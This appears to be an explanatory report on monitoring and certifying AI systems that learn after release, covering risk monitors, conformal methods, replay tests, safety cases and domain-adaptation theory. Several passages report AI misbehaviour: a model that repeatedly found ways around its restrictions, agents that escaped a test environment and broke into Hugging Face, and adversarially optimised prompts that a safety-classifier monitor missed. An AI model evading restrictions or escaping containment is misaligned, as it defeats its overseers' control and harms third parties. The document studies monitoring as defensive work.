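Recalibration also takes a lot of computation. With batches of 32 pictures and 1,000 stored ones, the monitor makes about 31 extra predictions for each picture in use. Schirmer and colleagues found that 100 stored pictures worked almost as well, with a slight delay when the shift was gradual.

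### A hundred labels a night

A newer approach uses some labels. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that monitors using no labels need many inputs to detect anything and rest on assumptions that are hard to check. They combine a few true labels with many from a second model, whose labels can be wrong.

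Suppose the second model labels 10,000 of the van's pictures, and the classifier disagrees with 12% of those labels. A person also labels 100 randomly chosen pictures. On these 100, the classifier's true error is 20%, but its error measured against the second model's labels is 13%. Those labels understate the error by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 7% = 19%. If the second model is poor, the correction varies more between samples, but the estimate is still right on average. If the second model is good, the estimate varies less than one based on the 100 true labels alone, so the alarm can sound earlier.

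The resulting false-alarm guarantee does not require an assumption like Assumption 1. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, a radio receiver, and a language model whose answers another language model graded. They report faster and more accurate detection than with earlier monitors.

The 100 pictures the person labels must still be a fair sample of the pictures taken during use. Labelling only pictures from moments when a driver braked would bias the estimate. If the van is to detect ice, someone has to label pictures from icy roads using information that the pictures don't contain, such as a report from the driver. If a developer can arrange this, a small nightly sample is a much better basis for a safety claim than an assumption about the model's confidence. But the guarantee still covers only false alarms, and 100 pictures may include just two or three hazards.

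### Moving entropy back towards normal

Monitoring can also control the updates. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) presents POEM, a method that uses a betting-based test for changes in the model's entropy to set how far the model adapts.

The developer first records the entropies of the source model's predictions on unlabelled source pictures. In use, each new prediction gets a rank u between 0 and 1. A rank of 0.9 means that its entropy is higher than 90% of the recorded ones. If nothing has changed, the ranks are spread evenly and average 0.5. POEM bets that they don't, and multiplies its stake by

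1 + ε(u − 0.5),

where ε is the size and direction of the bet, chosen from earlier pictures. If fog has produced a run of high ranks, ε might be 1, and a new rank of 0.9 would multiply the stake by 1.4. The same bet determines a target rank for the update:

target = u + ε(u² − u)/2.

For a rank of 0.9, the target is 0.855, so the update makes the prediction a little more confident. If the model had become too confident, with ε at −1 and a rank of 0.1, the target would be 0.145 and the update would make it less confident. Tent always reduces entropy, so it cannot correct overconfidence this way. When the ranks average 0.5, ε stays near zero and the parameters hardly change.

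On the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, POEM raised the accuracy of a vision transformer from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for EATA and 62.2% for Tent. On a ResNet-50, POEM raised accuracy from 31.4% to 38.9%, while Tent lowered it to 25.5%. On uncorrupted images, all the methods kept roughly the original accuracy, but POEM changed the parameters least, which is useful protection against unnecessary updates.

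It is weaker protection against harmful ones, because entropy can change without any rise in error. Bar and colleagues note that a change in class frequencies, like the van's move to the mountain road, could trigger adaptation when the model doesn't need it. Entropy can also return to normal while the error stays high, because the updates push entropy back towards its old distribution. As they do so, the stake in the bet stops growing. After adaptation, the ResNet-50's entropies were close to those on source pictures, but its average accuracy on the most severe corruptions was still below 40%.

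### Adjusting the caution instead of the model

Adaptive conformal inference leaves the prediction model to its developer and adjusts how cautiously the system answers. For each input, the system gives a set of possible answers, called a prediction set. The van's classifier might answer "clear", "hazard" or "either", and treat "either" as a reason to slow down. In the version that Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose, a setting a(t) controls the size of the sets, with lower values giving larger sets. After each answer, the system updates it:

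a(t+1) = a(t) + γ × (target miss rate − miss).

The miss term is 1 if the set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers a(t) by 0.0045, and each success raises it by 0.0005. a(t) therefore has no net change when one set in ten is a miss.

Gibbs and Candès prove that, starting from this target, the observed miss rate over T answers differs from 10% by at most about 181/T. The gap is therefore at most about 18 percentage points after 1,000 answers and 0.6 points after the van's 30,000 pictures. This limit is certain and assumes nothing about how the world changes, so it still applies when the van drives on ice.

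This depends on having true labels. If the system used its own best guess as the label, any set that contained the guess would count as a success, and the sets would shrink until they were empty. The paper's example predicts the daily volatility of share prices, and nobody has to label the data because the true volatility can be calculated from market prices. For the lender Fannie Mae, adaptive sets stayed close to their target during the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed sets often missed.

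The guarantee also holds only on average. If hazards are rare enough, sets that always include "clear" on safe roads could still meet a 10% target even if they leave out "hazard" when a branch is lying in the road.

### Monitoring a chatbot's safety filter

Companies that run chatbots often use a safety classifier, a separate model that scores prompts for harmfulness and blocks the worst. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect changes in these scores without labels. The classifiers' weights stayed fixed, but the experiments exposed weaknesses that would also affect monitors for models that keep learning after release.

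The monitor measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the latest 100 or 200 scores and an earlier sample. If 90% of the earlier scores were below 0.1 but only half of the latest ones are, the gap is at least 0.4. Using only recent scores avoids the dilution that slows a running average, but loses the guarantee that holds at every moment. Leong instead set the threshold by running the monitor on streams with no shift.

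In each of 800 runs, a classifier received 500 harmless prompts and then 300 from a different source, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) or harmful requests in mixed languages. The alarm sounded in every run. In 106 runs, it sounded before the change or also sounded on a matching stream with no change, so Leong counts the other 86.8% as valid detections. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

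These figures don't measure how well the monitor detects errors. Most of the new prompts were harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have shifted and set off the alarm. The monitor could also miss real failures. Leong used 22 prompts whose endings an attacker's program had optimised to make one classifier score them as safe. The monitor on that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. The sample is small, but the result resembles the ice example, because the classifier's wrong answers look like ordinary confident ones.

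False alarms also became more common with realistic traffic. When the harmless prompts came from a mixture of sources, including code and creative writing, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

Leong also tried to repair the classifiers' prediction sets after an alarm by giving more weight to stored examples that resembled the new prompts. For three of the four classifiers, the software separated old and new prompts so completely that every stored example received the same minimum weight. The adjustment then did almost nothing, and the software gave no error message. Compressing the classifier's internal representation to 32 numbers fixed the problem in one test, raising the share of sets with the correct answer from 55.5% to 88.5% for Meta's Llama Guard. Leong did not measure this benefit on the other kinds of shift.

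### After the alarm

In Schirmer and colleagues' procedure, an alarm ends the adaptation. The developer can then restore the source model or take the system out of service for retraining. The alarm doesn't indicate which is better, because it responds to a rise in error whatever the cause. Restoring the source model will help if bad updates caused the rise, but if thick fog caused it, the source model may be even worse, as it was in the test with gradually increasing noise. In that case the van needs to stop or hand over to the driver.

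The amount of harm done before the alarm also matters. A delay of 25 batches is short for a service that sorts holiday photographs, where a few hundred mistakes do little harm. The van processes one batch a minute, so at 50 km/h it would travel about 21 km in the 25 minutes before the alarm.

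## The case for assessing the learning process instead of one version

An error alarm sounds only after the van has driven with a failing classifier, and nobody can test 600 new models a day by hand. But those models all come from the same source model and update rule, and differ only because the pictures differ. A developer could therefore assess the rule before release by running it through many possible days and checking the resulting models. The developer could then make a claim about how often learning goes wrong that also covers models that don't exist yet.

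### A hundred recorded days

Suppose vans with a frozen classifier record 100 ten-hour days on town roads, and people label the pictures afterwards. For each day, the developer starts from the source model, switches learning on and feeds in the pictures in their original order, without the labels. The developer then counts the mistakes using the labels. A day fails if the error rate exceeds 15% in any hour, and none of the 100 days fails.

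If each day had a chance p of failing, the chance of getting 100 independent days without a failure would be (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295,

so with 95% confidence the chance of failure is below about 3% a day. One failure among the 100 would have raised the ceiling to about 4.7%.

This bound requires the days to be independent but not the pictures within a day, so it still holds if a van spends a minute behind one lorry and takes many nearly identical pictures. But the bound is weak. At 3%, a fleet of a hundred vans could have three failures a day, and lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 days without a failure.

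It also covers only days like the recorded ones. Each replay ran for ten hours from the source model, so if a van keeps its updates overnight, its second day starts from parameters that no replay started from. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants evaluators to report how long their results remain valid, and here that would be ten hours after a reset. The recordings may also not be independent. If the 100 came from 20 dates with five vans each, and vans out on the same date always passed or failed together, the developer would have only 20 independent results and a ceiling of about 14%. A developer who adjusted the step size until all 100 days passed would need fresh recordings, just as it can't certify a box on the pictures it used to size the box.

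Most systems fail the condition that the model's outputs must not influence its later inputs. If a warning makes the driver brake or turn, the camera captures different images from the ones in the recording. A chatbot user's second message responds to the first answer, and an adapted model might have given a different answer.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes replay with a system that acts. The company had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, after it repeatedly found ways around its restrictions. To test new safeguards, OpenAI rebuilt a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and let it act again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But OpenAI warns in a footnote that the model didn't necessarily misbehave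 in the same way each time, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction.

A fixed recording is enough to test when an alarm would have sounded. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay tested a safeguard around a model, not an update rule.

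### From a state to a profile

Pacchiardi and colleagues want to assess general-purpose systems by their trajectories, meaning the paths their behaviour takes as they learn. They describe a system after turn t of session s by its state, z(s,t), which includes its weights, its stored memories and the conversation so far. An update rule U produces the next state:

next state = U(current state, input, output, feedback).

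A system that learns only from unlabelled inputs gets no feedback, but its outputs can still affect its next state. It samples each answer from a probability distribution that depends on its state as well as the input, so the same question can get different answers in March and in June.

An evaluator can't make use of a state with billions of numbers, or compare two systems' states number by number. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore borrow from psychology, which describes people by fairly stable traits rather than by their genes and life history. They describe a system by its behavioural profile, which records capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). For a chatbot, a very small profile might contain a score for writing software exploits and the harmful-compliance rate. If the score rises from 40 to 55 points and the rate from 1% to 6% in the month after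 release, the system has become both better at writing exploits and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Any such profile leaves things out. A general score doesn't show whether a system has memorised a customer's billing record or has an operator's permission to send payments. Learning can also change traits that nobody thought to measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a developer that rewarded a "Nerdy" personality in a model and found that the model talked about goblins more often. The developer trained the model deliberately, so the example shows that such side effects happen but not how often everyday learning would cause them.

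### Simulated users and forecasts

To find out what a system could become, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose "trajectory elicitation sandboxes", test environments that put many copies of the system through long histories before release. Evaluators can write the inputs themselves, have simulated users react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its next task. At regular intervals, they switch learning off and measure each copy's profile.

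With enough histories, evaluators could estimate how often ordinary use leads to a dangerous profile. They could also measure how much effort an attacker would need to produce one, for example by sending a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually weaken the system's refusals. Simulated users avoid the problem with recordings because they respond to whatever the adapted model says. The 3% calculation still works for 100 simulated histories, but the result applies to simulated users, and no statistical formula accounts for how they differ from real people.

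The sandbox also produces training data for a second tool, the predictive monitor. Each example pairs a state and the interactions that followed with the profile measured afterwards. After release, the monitor forecasts the profile of a particular copy. For example, it might predict that a chatbot's harmful-compliance rate will rise from 1% to 4% over the next hundred sessions, with a plausible range of 2% to 9%. If the agreed limit is 5%, the operator can stop the learning while the rate is still 1%. An alarm based on the error rate would go off only after harm had occurred.

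The paper reports no experiments of its own. Its example of a working forecast is a statistical model, built by Bigelow and colleagues, that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within a conversation. The language model's weights were fixed, so the result is little evidence that anyone could forecast the effect of weight updates.

### Histories that diverge

Forecasting works only if similar states lead to similar results. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning systems may be chaotic, as the weather is, so that tiny differences grow exponentially:

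difference after t sessions = initial difference × e^(λt).

The growth rate λ is called a Lyapunov exponent. If λ is 0.69, differences double every session, so a difference of 0.0001 grows to 0.1 in about ten sessions. Measuring the initial state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about three sessions. Adding random noise to the updates doesn't remove the problem. A user who reacts to the system can make its path either steadier or more erratic. A single pair of diverging histories demonstrates chaos, but ruling it out requires showing that no such pair exists.

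Another obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, states it tends to settle into. In entropy minimisation, for example, a step on a single prediction pushes it further towards the side it is already on. After many steps on the same picture, a 51% probability of "hazard" ends up near 100% and a 49% one near 0%. If every history in a sandbox started above 50%, testers would never see the probability fall towards 0%. In a large model, the boundaries between states that lead to different attractors may be very intricate, and an attacker can search for inputs that push the system across one.

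Chaos can make it impossible to forecast what one particular copy will do, but it doesn't invalidate the 3% upper bound from 100 clean replays, which assumes only that the histories are independent and typical. Rare attractors don't invalidate the bound either, but the bound doesn't rule them out. If one history in a thousand leads to a dangerous state, 100 replays have about a 90% chance of missing it. The bound doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the history.

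Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers can avoid some of this by using contractive update rules, which bring different states closer together. For instance, a rule might halve a parameter's distance from its source value at every update and then add a nudge of at most 0.01 that depends only on the new pictures. The parameter could never end up more than 0.02 from its source value, because 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + … = 0.02. Two vans that receive the same pictures would soon have nearly the same parameters, whatever they received before. The drawback is that earlier learning fades quickly, since less than a thousandth of any nudge is left after ten more updates.

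They also suggest limiting how much experience a system accumulates, so that its behaviour stays predictable. For the van, this could mean a reset every night. A circuit breaker could pause or undo learning when monitoring can no longer show how the system's behaviour is changing.

### Objections to judging a process

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a system with a few well-defined tasks can be assessed by running the full set of tests after every learning step, the simpler approach in research on traditional online learning. They say this doesn't work for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. They accept that output filters will still block plainly harmful answers, but expect the filters to miss new abilities or catch them too late.

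Developers might also say that they already explore what a model could become by fine-tuning and attacking it before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but point out that these tests don't use what a particular copy later experiences. Another objection is that users already build agents from language models faster than anyone can test them. The reply is that those agents also learn, at least within a session, so evaluators need trajectory tests for them anyway.

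The most serious objection is that every general-purpose learning system may be chaotic or have hidden attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that nobody knows yet and that their programme would collect the evidence. That uncertainty is a good reason to start the research, which they recommend doing with systems that already learn from context and stored notes, but it doesn't justify releasing a weight-updating system before the results are in.

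### Keeping a safety case up to date

A replay result can support a claim in a safety case, but the claim needs review whenever conditions change. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015 to keep the argument current while a system is in use. Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea in 2024 to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticised the way AI safety researchers have adopted safety cases. In other industries, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because it passed a test flight. By this standard, 100 clean replays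 are not enough on their own. A cap on the size of each update, with a reason for choosing it, would be the kind of evidence they want.

For the van, one claim might read: "On town roads, the chance that a day's learning raises the hourly error rate above 15% is below 3%." The developer lists what the evidence depends on and gives each item a trigger:

| Basis of the evidence | What each van records | What triggers a review |
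|---|---|---|
| One update rule and step size | Software version and settings | Any change |
| Ten hours of learning | Updates since the last reset | Update 601 |
| Town roads | Location | Leaving the mapped area |
| How far the parameters moved in the replays | Distance from the source model | More than 0.80, the largest distance in any replay |

This approach is attractive because most updates trigger no review. But suppose a van's 412th update would increase its distance from 0.78 to 0.83. The van holds the update back and keeps its old parameters, and the developer reviews the claim. Testing the new parameters on labelled pictures could show that this one model is acceptable, but it wouldn't explain why the distance was greater than in any replay. If the depot has fitted new cameras, the recordings no longer represent the fleet, and the claim has no support until the developer makes new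 recordings.

Some reviews will find nothing wrong. Even if conditions haven't changed, a new day has a 1 in 101 chance of moving the parameters further than all 100 replays did, so a fleet of a hundred vans would trigger about one such review a day. The developer could record more days or set a higher limit, but would need separate evidence to justify a higher limit.

### Safety cases for training runs

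OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to a learning process, though only to its own training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

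Some of the details resemble a dynamic safety case. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 explains that someone outside the training team writes a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run when a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the safety case. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, says that any research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, and that OpenAI can stop a model within 35 seconds.

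None of this covers learning from users. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers more of a model's life, in three stages: research, use by employees, and public release. A model must pass a safety review to enter the next stage. That arrangement suits a model that finishes training before public release, but a model that learned from its users would be in training and in public use at the same time.

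Another commitment could in principle cover learning in use. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and will revise a report if further training changes what the model can do. The imaginary CodeBot also took six months to drift away from its test results, so the revision rule would matter more than the schedule, but someone would have to notice the change first. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes OpenAI's later proposal for industry-wide limits, which would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. That proposal does not address changes to a model that has already been released.

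Outsiders are starting to check some of these arguments. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose first work will complement its safety cases for models in training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

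### Drift limits, update logs and internal checks

Some of the tools that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative called for in January 2026 now exist in part.

Proven drift limits exist for small systems, in the form of certified regions. For a large language model, anyone with access to the weights can calculate how far they have moved, but nobody has shown how far they can move before the model becomes unsafe. The Initiative also suggests dividing a model into a stable part that holds its safety behaviour and a flexible part that learns. Current models use the same weights for both.

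The Initiative wants update logs detailed enough for an investigator to work out how learning changed a model's behaviour. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing records of agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter. These records show what an agent did, but an investigator of a learning system also needs to know how each experience changed the weights. For the van, the developer could recreate any of the day's models from a log of every batch in order, the random numbers used and a nightly copy of the parameters. The developer could then replay the day without a suspect batch and see whether the failure disappears.

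The most ambitious proposal is to check the mechanisms inside the model. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates. This would take less work than testing thousands of harmful requests, and it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed.

Business Today reports that OpenAI already uses a simpler kind of internal check to monitor its frontier training runs. Activation probes first check for particular patterns in a model's internal signals, and other models then examine anything suspicious. According to thezvi, Goodfire, one of the four outside assessors, will also analyse model internals during training.

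A probe that works on a model's current weights may fail after those weights are updated. Suppose a probe computes 3u − 2v from two internal signals and flags a request as harmful when the result is positive. In the source model, a harmful request produces u = 1 and v = 0, so the score is 3. If updates change how the model represents harmful requests, so that they produce u = 0 and v = 1, the score becomes −2 and the probe misses them, even if the model still refuses every one. The signals can also stay the same but stop leading to a refusal, in which case the probe still flags harmful requests that the model no longer refuses. The Initiative calls for methods that follow a mechanism through millions of updates, and describes this as an open research problem.

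## Can unlabelled inputs show that an update helped?

A certified region protects the van's answers on town roads, and a replay of recorded days limits how often learning goes badly wrong there. Neither shows whether an update made in this morning's fog improved the van's answers in that fog, for which the van has thousands of pictures but no labels.

Suppose the source model and the adapted model both classify 20,000 of these pictures and disagree on 1,000. There are only two classes, so exactly one model is right about each disputed picture. If the adapted model is right about all of them, the update lowered the error rate by 5 percentage points, and if the source model is, the update raised it by 5 points. The van could have taken exactly the same pictures in either case.

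Entropy, confidence, normalisation statistics and the predictions of other models are all computed from the pictures and the parameters, which are the same in both worlds. A fixed rule for keeping or discarding the update therefore gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them. Deciding by coin toss is wrong half the time in each. Taking more pictures doesn't help, because the two worlds can match on those too.

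In general, if the models disagree on a share D of the inputs, and the adapted model is right in a share q of those disagreements, then

change in error rate = D × (1 − 2q).

A developer can measure D without labels, and so knows that the update can gain or lose at most 5 points here. Measuring q requires labels or an assumption that links the answers to the inputs. Most positive theoretical results either make such an assumption or let the system decline to answer.

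### Labels on odd points, tests on even ones

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned the two-worlds argument into theorems about every possible learning method. The learner gets labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled ones from the new, and has to do nearly as well in the new conditions as the best classifier in some chosen class. They examined three assumptions:

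1. The shift is a covariate shift, so the relation between input and answer stays the same.
2. The old and new inputs are similar, in the sense that any two classifiers in the class disagree about equally often on both.
3. Some single classifier in the class does well in both conditions. The lowest total of its two error rates is λ.

Earlier work had shown that the second and third assumptions together are enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift can't replace either one. If either is missing, then for any learner and any number of examples, some labelling of the new inputs gives the learner an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

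One construction places the inputs along a line. The training inputs sit at odd multiples of a tiny step and are all labelled "clear". The inputs in use sit at even multiples. The two sets look alike, because any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each. But no point belongs to both, so the even points could all be "clear" or all be "hazard" without breaking the covariate shift assumption. The learner receives the same data either way, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more.

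This is less contrived than it looks. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when there are very many possible inputs, the same one rarely appears in both samples, so covariate shift is compatible with almost any answers. The van, for example, never takes the same photograph twice, so the assumption helps only when combined with another, such as that similar pictures have similar answers.

Reweighting gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose each input is a score from 0 to 1, and a classifier can only answer "hazard" below some cut-off and "clear" above it. In training, scores are spread evenly, and the right answer is "hazard" up to 0.7, "clear" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "hazard" again above 0.9. The best cut-off is 0.7, with an error of 10%. If every score in use is above 0.9, this classifier is always wrong, and reweighting fixes it by moving the cut-off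 to 1. But if the right answer above 0.9 has also changed to "clear", reweighting replaces a classifier that is always right with one that is always wrong. The new inputs are identical in both cases, so they can't show whether reweighting helped.

In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, however, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which unlabelled inputs provably help. The learner still needs more examples as the number of possible inputs grows, but under strong assumptions nearly all the extra ones can be unlabelled.

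### Why a standard Bayesian ignores the fog

A Bayesian classifier considers many possible parameter settings and gives each a probability according to how well it explains the labelled data. In the standard version, one set of parameters determines which inputs occur, and an independent set determines their answers. Zhou and Levine (2021) explain in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* that unlabelled inputs do not help such a model predict answers, because they leave the probabilities for the second set unchanged. Even a million unlabelled pictures of foggy roads, which would teach the model a great deal about fog, would not help it tell which roads are hazardous.

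To change this, Zhou and Levine assume that the inputs a classifier meets usually have one clear answer, even if nobody has supplied it. They multiply the probability of each parameter setting by

exp(−α × average entropy of its predictions on the new inputs),

where α sets the strength of the assumption. Suppose two settings explain the labelled data equally well, but on foggy pictures one is 95% sure of its answers and the other 60% sure. Their average entropies are about 0.20 and 0.67. With α at 10, the first setting becomes more than 100 times as probable as the second.

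This gives entropy minimisation a justification, but the assumption is about the pictures, not the classifier, so a setting that makes the classifier confidently wrong gains as much probability as one that makes it confidently right. Zhou and Levine also warn that the method makes any single model overconfident, so they adapt several separately trained models and average their predictions. This improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates on their image benchmarks, which suggests the assumption often suits such benchmarks.

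### Three explanations for 34%

A more specific assumption can settle whether an update helped. Suppose a screening model flags every scan that shows a shadow. In the labelled data, half the patients were ill, and the model flagged 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. At a new clinic it flags 34% of patients. Under label shift, ill and healthy patients look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. If π is the share who are ill, then

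0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.34,

which gives π = 20%. This works for any classifier that flags the two groups at different rates. The smaller the difference, the more a sampling error in the 34% distorts the result.

The developer can now judge an update. Suppose that after the update, the model requires a darker shadow before it flags a patient, so that on the labelled data it flags 75% of the ill and 8% of the healthy. The error rate at the clinic falls from 18% to 11.4%, although in the original population it would have risen from 15% to 16.5%. The unlabelled inputs therefore show that the update reduced errors at the clinic, provided the label-shift assumption is true. But the updated model misses 25% of ill patients, up from 10%, so it may be less safe even though it makes fewer errors.

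Suppose instead that a scanner fault adds shadows to healthy scans, raising the false-positive rate to about 31%. Then 34% of patients would also be flagged if only 5% were ill, since 0.9 × 5% + 0.31 × 95% is about 34%. Covariate shift gives a third answer. Fewer scans show a shadow, but a patient whose scan shows one is as likely to be ill as before.

| What changed | Patients who are ill | Model's error rate | Flagged patients who are ill |
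|---|---|---|---|
| Illness became rarer (label shift) | 20% | 18% | 53% |
| Shadows became rarer but kept their meaning (covariate shift) | 35% | 13.5% | 82% |
| The scanner adds shadows to healthy scans | 5% | 30% | 13% |

Under label shift, the darker-shadow rule should flag about 21% of patients. A very different figure would rule label shift out, but a matching figure wouldn't confirm it, because a scanner fault could raise both false-positive rates by just enough to produce the same figures.

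Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, for an arbitrary classifier, a developer can work out its accuracy in new conditions if and only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relation between inputs and answers. Label shift meets this condition, and so does covariate shift, but only if every new input could also have occurred in training. If a developer knows only that the shift is one of these two, no single method will be right in both cases. According to *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022), most assumptions of this kind are untestable in practice, and few researchers test them even in controlled experiments, where testing might be possible.

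The label-shift correction takes almost no computation and can still be used after repeated updates. After each update, the developer has to measure the two flagging rates again on stored labelled scans that were not used in the update.

### Counting the doubtful answers

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical way to estimate accuracy, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of stored labelled inputs below it equals the model's error rate on those inputs. If the van's classifier gets 6% of its stored pictures wrong, and 6% of the stored pictures have a confidence below 0.71, the threshold is 0.71. If 22% of the foggy pictures then fall below 0.71, the estimated error rate in fog is 22%.

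Across image and language benchmarks with both artificial and natural shifts, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. ATC is therefore useful for warning that a fixed model may be getting worse, but it comes with no guarantee, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail for some shifts. On ice, for example, the estimate would stay at 6%. Like Assumption 1 of the risk monitor, ATC requires the relation between the model's errors and its confidence to stay roughly as it was before.

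Comparing two versions of a model this way is riskier. As with the risk monitor, the developer has to use the stored pictures to choose a new threshold after each entropy update. This works only if the update inflated confidence on those pictures in the same way as on foggy ones.

### A random half of the foggy pictures

Vapnik's bounds for transductive learning avoid assumptions about the shift, because they concern a fixed pool of inputs. Suppose the depot has 4,000 foggy pictures and a person labels 2,000 of them, chosen at random. A simple bound of Vapnik's type limits the error on the other half:

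unlabelled error ≤ labelled error + 2√( ln(N/δ) / 2n ).

Here n is the number of labelled pictures, 2,000, and N is the number of models considered. The factor of 2 is there because the two equal halves differ from each other by twice as much as either differs from the whole pool. At 95% confidence, the margin is 6.1 points for the source model and one adapted model, and 9.7 points for all 600 of a day's models.

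The models may learn from all 4,000 pictures, as long as they don't use the labels. If they do, N must be the number of ways the class of models could label the pool. For a linear classifier with ten features, this widens the margin to about 28 points. The bound takes almost no computation, although finding the best model in a large class can be very slow.

The guarantee can cover any number of updates if N counts them all, but it applies only to pictures in the pool. Extending it to tomorrow's pictures requires labelling a new random sample. Labels from sunny days don't help, because the proof requires every picture in the pool to have had the same chance of being labelled.

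### Preparing for the worst labels

Training on a model's own guesses long predates test-time adaptation. Loog (2015), in *Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification*, traces it to the 1960s and 1970s and describes how performance can get much worse as the number of unlabelled examples grows. This often happens when no model in the class can fit the data properly, although extra labelled data usually helps even then.

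Loog's alternative compares each candidate with the supervised model, the one trained only on labelled data. It chooses the parameters that maximise

the minimum, over all possible labels for the new inputs, of (candidate's log-likelihood − supervised model's log-likelihood).

The log-likelihood measures how probable a model makes the whole data set, inputs and answers together. Comparing the supervised model with itself gives a score of zero, whatever the labels are. The candidate with the best worst-case score therefore scores at least zero under any labels, including the true ones, even if nobody knows them.

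This doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument, because describing the inputs better can raise a model's likelihood. Loog applies the method to linear discriminant analysis, which represents each class as a bell-shaped cloud. The average of all the inputs has to equal the weighted average of the class centres, so unlabelled inputs help to locate the centres. Loog argues that the result here is strictly better than the supervised model, and in experiments error rates on separate test sets also fell.

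The guarantee doesn't cover error rates, though. Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.01 to the right answers for three pictures, while another assigns 0.45 to each. The second model makes the three right answers much more probable as a set, but if there are two classes, it gets all three pictures wrong and the first model gets only one wrong. The guarantee also covers only the examples used for fitting, and only classifiers that assign likelihoods. The number of possible labellings doubles with every new picture, so Loog resorts to a heuristic search for linear discriminant analysis.

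Repeated updates break the guarantee if each one uses the previous model as its baseline. With daily updates, Monday's model is at least as good as the supervised model on Monday's data, and Tuesday's is at least as good as Monday's on Tuesday's data, but this doesn't guarantee that Tuesday's model is at least as good as the supervised one. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping all the data and comparing each update with the original supervised model.

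### Refusing the disputed pictures

A system that may abstain doesn't have to guess which of the two worlds it is in. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give an algorithm, Rejectron, that works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Search the same class for a rival that agrees with it on all the labelled inputs but disagrees on many of the new ones.
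3. Refuse to classify the inputs on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until no rival disagrees on more than a share ε of the new inputs.

The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and hasn't changed. The true rule then agrees with all the labelled data, so it is a possible rival. If the classifier were wrong on more than ε of the new inputs it had accepted, the search would have found the true rule or a stronger rival and continued. This holds even if an attacker who knows the classifier chooses the new inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no method could offer this protection without access to the new, unlabelled inputs.

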